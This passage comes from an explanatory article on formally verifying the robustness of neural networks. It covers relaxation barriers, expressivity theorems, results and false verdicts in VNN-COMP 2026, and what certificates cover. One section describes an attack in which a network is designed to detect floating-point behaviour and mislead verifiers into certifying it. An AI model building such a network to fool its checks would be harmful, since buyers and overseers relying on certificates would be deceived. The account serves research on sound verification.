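| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

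The verifier settled 95% of the 60,000 cases, so most cases for these networks can be verified even though the problem is NP-complete. The remaining 5% used almost 35 days of computing time without producing an answer. Because those cases are unresolved, the wide network may be more robust than the standard network at 2/255, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Further progress in certified training at this perturbation size may therefore depend as much on faster verifiers as on better loss functions.

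### The convex relaxation barrier

Verifiers would need less branching if their initial bounds were tight. Most fast verifiers replace each ReLU with a convex region that contains its graph. The smallest such region for a single unstable unit is a triangle, with the ReLU as its two lower sides and a straight line above. Interval bounds and CROWN's pairs of lines both give larger regions that contain this triangle.

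In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked how much a verifier would gain by using the triangle relaxation of each ReLU without further approximation. They brought the existing verifiers based on linear relaxations into one framework and computed the tightest bounds it allows. This took more than 22 CPU-years on MNIST and CIFAR networks, some trained normally and some for robustness. Even these bounds did little to close the gap between what PGD could break and what existing verifiers could prove. They concluded that this whole class of methods faces a barrier that computing the same relaxation faster or more cleverly can't remove.

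In the example with two identical units, each unit's triangle at x = 0 contains every value from 0 to 0.5, so the relaxation allows h₁ = 0 together with h₂ = 0.5. The lower bound on the score is then 0, although the true minimum is 0.5. Changing the slopes can't raise this bound, because the error comes from relaxing each unit separately. A relaxation that covers both units at once can include the constraint h₁ = h₂, which raises the bound to 0.5.

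The barrier applies only to relaxations that describe a ReLU by the single number entering it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one unit at a time but accounts for all the separate values that make up that number. In experiments, its fast algorithm outperformed the strongest possible method within the barrier. This approach is also limited, because finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem.

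### What intervals can express

Many networks can compute the same function, so a loose bound on one may not matter if training can produce another with a tight bound. Some theorems therefore concern whether there is a ReLU network that computes a given function and has exact bounds.

Interval bounds are exact if all the weights are non-negative. Raising an input then never lowers any neuron's value, so all the upper limits occur together at one corner of the input box and all the lower limits at the opposite corner. The bounds can be loose for functions that fall and then rise, such as the absolute value |x|. The usual network for |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, interval bounds give a range of 0 to 2, but the true range is 0 to 1. No ReLU network for |x| has exact interval bounds on every interval.

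*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that linear relaxations don't have this particular limitation. For any convex piecewise linear function of one input, such as |x|, the triangle relaxation and a CROWN-like relaxation called DeepPoly can both be exact. The triangle relaxation is exact for exponentially more of the networks that compute such a function than DeepPoly is. Multi-neuron relaxations, which bound groups of units together, can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one input, using a single-layer network.

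These results assume a single input, while an image has thousands. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even multi-neuron relaxations can't always give exact bounds for general ReLU networks. They also prove that exact bounds become possible if the developer adds a polynomial number of carefully designed ReLUs to the network, or if the verifier divides the input region into convex pieces. With single-neuron relaxations, adding ReLUs doesn't work, and dividing the region takes more pieces.

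None of these theorems prevents certification of a particular image, which requires only a positive lower bound on the margin. If the true lowest margin is 2, a lower bound of 0.1 is far from exact but still proves robustness. This is why networks trained with interval bounds can have useful certified accuracy despite the theorems.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Near 100 million, for example, the common 32-bit format can represent only multiples of 8. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 and then subtracts 0.5 to get its score. With exact arithmetic the score is 0.5, which is positive, so the classification is correct. A program that adds the numbers from left to right loses the 1 to rounding and gets −0.5, while one that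 adds the two large numbers first gets 0.5.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this kind of discrepancy into an attack. They built networks that detect features of the system they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and use them to mislead the verifier. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also prove that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output without bounding the output of the deployed program. Bounding the deployed program's output takes considerably more computation, partly because the order of operations can vary between runs.

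The attack requires someone to design the network for it, so it mainly threatens a buyer who gets a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a certificate for it. In an ordinary trained network, rounding errors are usually tiny and probably matter only when the proved margin is close to zero. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU, but they entered it in VNN-COMP 2026, where it came third, on a machine with a GPU.

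Rounding also makes it hard to judge the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples whose inputs broke the limits by a small amount, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could score points. The 2026 rules required inputs to satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output met the condition only to within 0.0001, the counterexample still earned full points but didn't count as evidence against another verifier's claimed proof.

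### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers can also contain programming errors. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 entries received penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and CORA received one penalty each, while nnenum received 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. Many of these penalties were not for false proofs. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples Agate had found. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second without any penalties.

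The penalties probably understate the number of false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and accept a claimed proof unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox received credit for 204 proved properties, although it estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and searching, and its developer acknowledges that its verdicts aren't proofs. On the vision transformers, the verifier ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 123 for the runner-up. ACT may use a better method, but a program that reported every instance as robust would have had the same score, because the proposers had removed nearly all the instances with known counterexamples.

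Two sets of instances address this problem. One consists of 3-SAT formulas encoded as networks, half with solutions and half without, so the correct answers are known. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples hidden where attacks such as PGD are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed SoundnessBench, solved 59 of its 60 instances and received its only penalty on the remaining one. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on SoundnessBench.

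A stronger remedy is for verifiers to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. A checker would catch a false proof even if nobody had found a counterexample, though it would have to account for rounding in the deployed network.

### What a certificate covers

A correct certificate applies only to the perturbation set in the proof. Verifiers can handle changes other than pixel noise, but sometimes only very small ones. One set of 100 instances in VNN-COMP uses indoor photographs taken from a moving camera. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the instances, but the camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set attaches an image generator to a digit classifier to verify resistance to slanted digits. As with learned perturbation sets, the proof covers only the slants that the generator can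 produce.

For image classifiers, each certificate also covers only the ball around one image. Certifying 66% of the CIFAR-10 test images gives a statistical estimate for new photographs of the same kind, but proves nothing about any particular new photograph. ACAS Xu is different because its five inputs have a clear meaning, so Katz and colleagues could prove, for example, that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Nobody can write a similar condition that covers all the arrays of pixels that show a cat.

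An operator could run the verifier on each new image. If the verifier proves that the prediction is constant within ε of the new image, and an attacker changed the original by at most ε, then the original would have received the same prediction. This check doesn't need the original image, but it may take minutes per image. It may also fail for an altered image near the edge of the region where the prediction is constant, unless the original is robust to changes of up to 2ε. The proof also can't establish that the prediction is correct, because the new image has no label.
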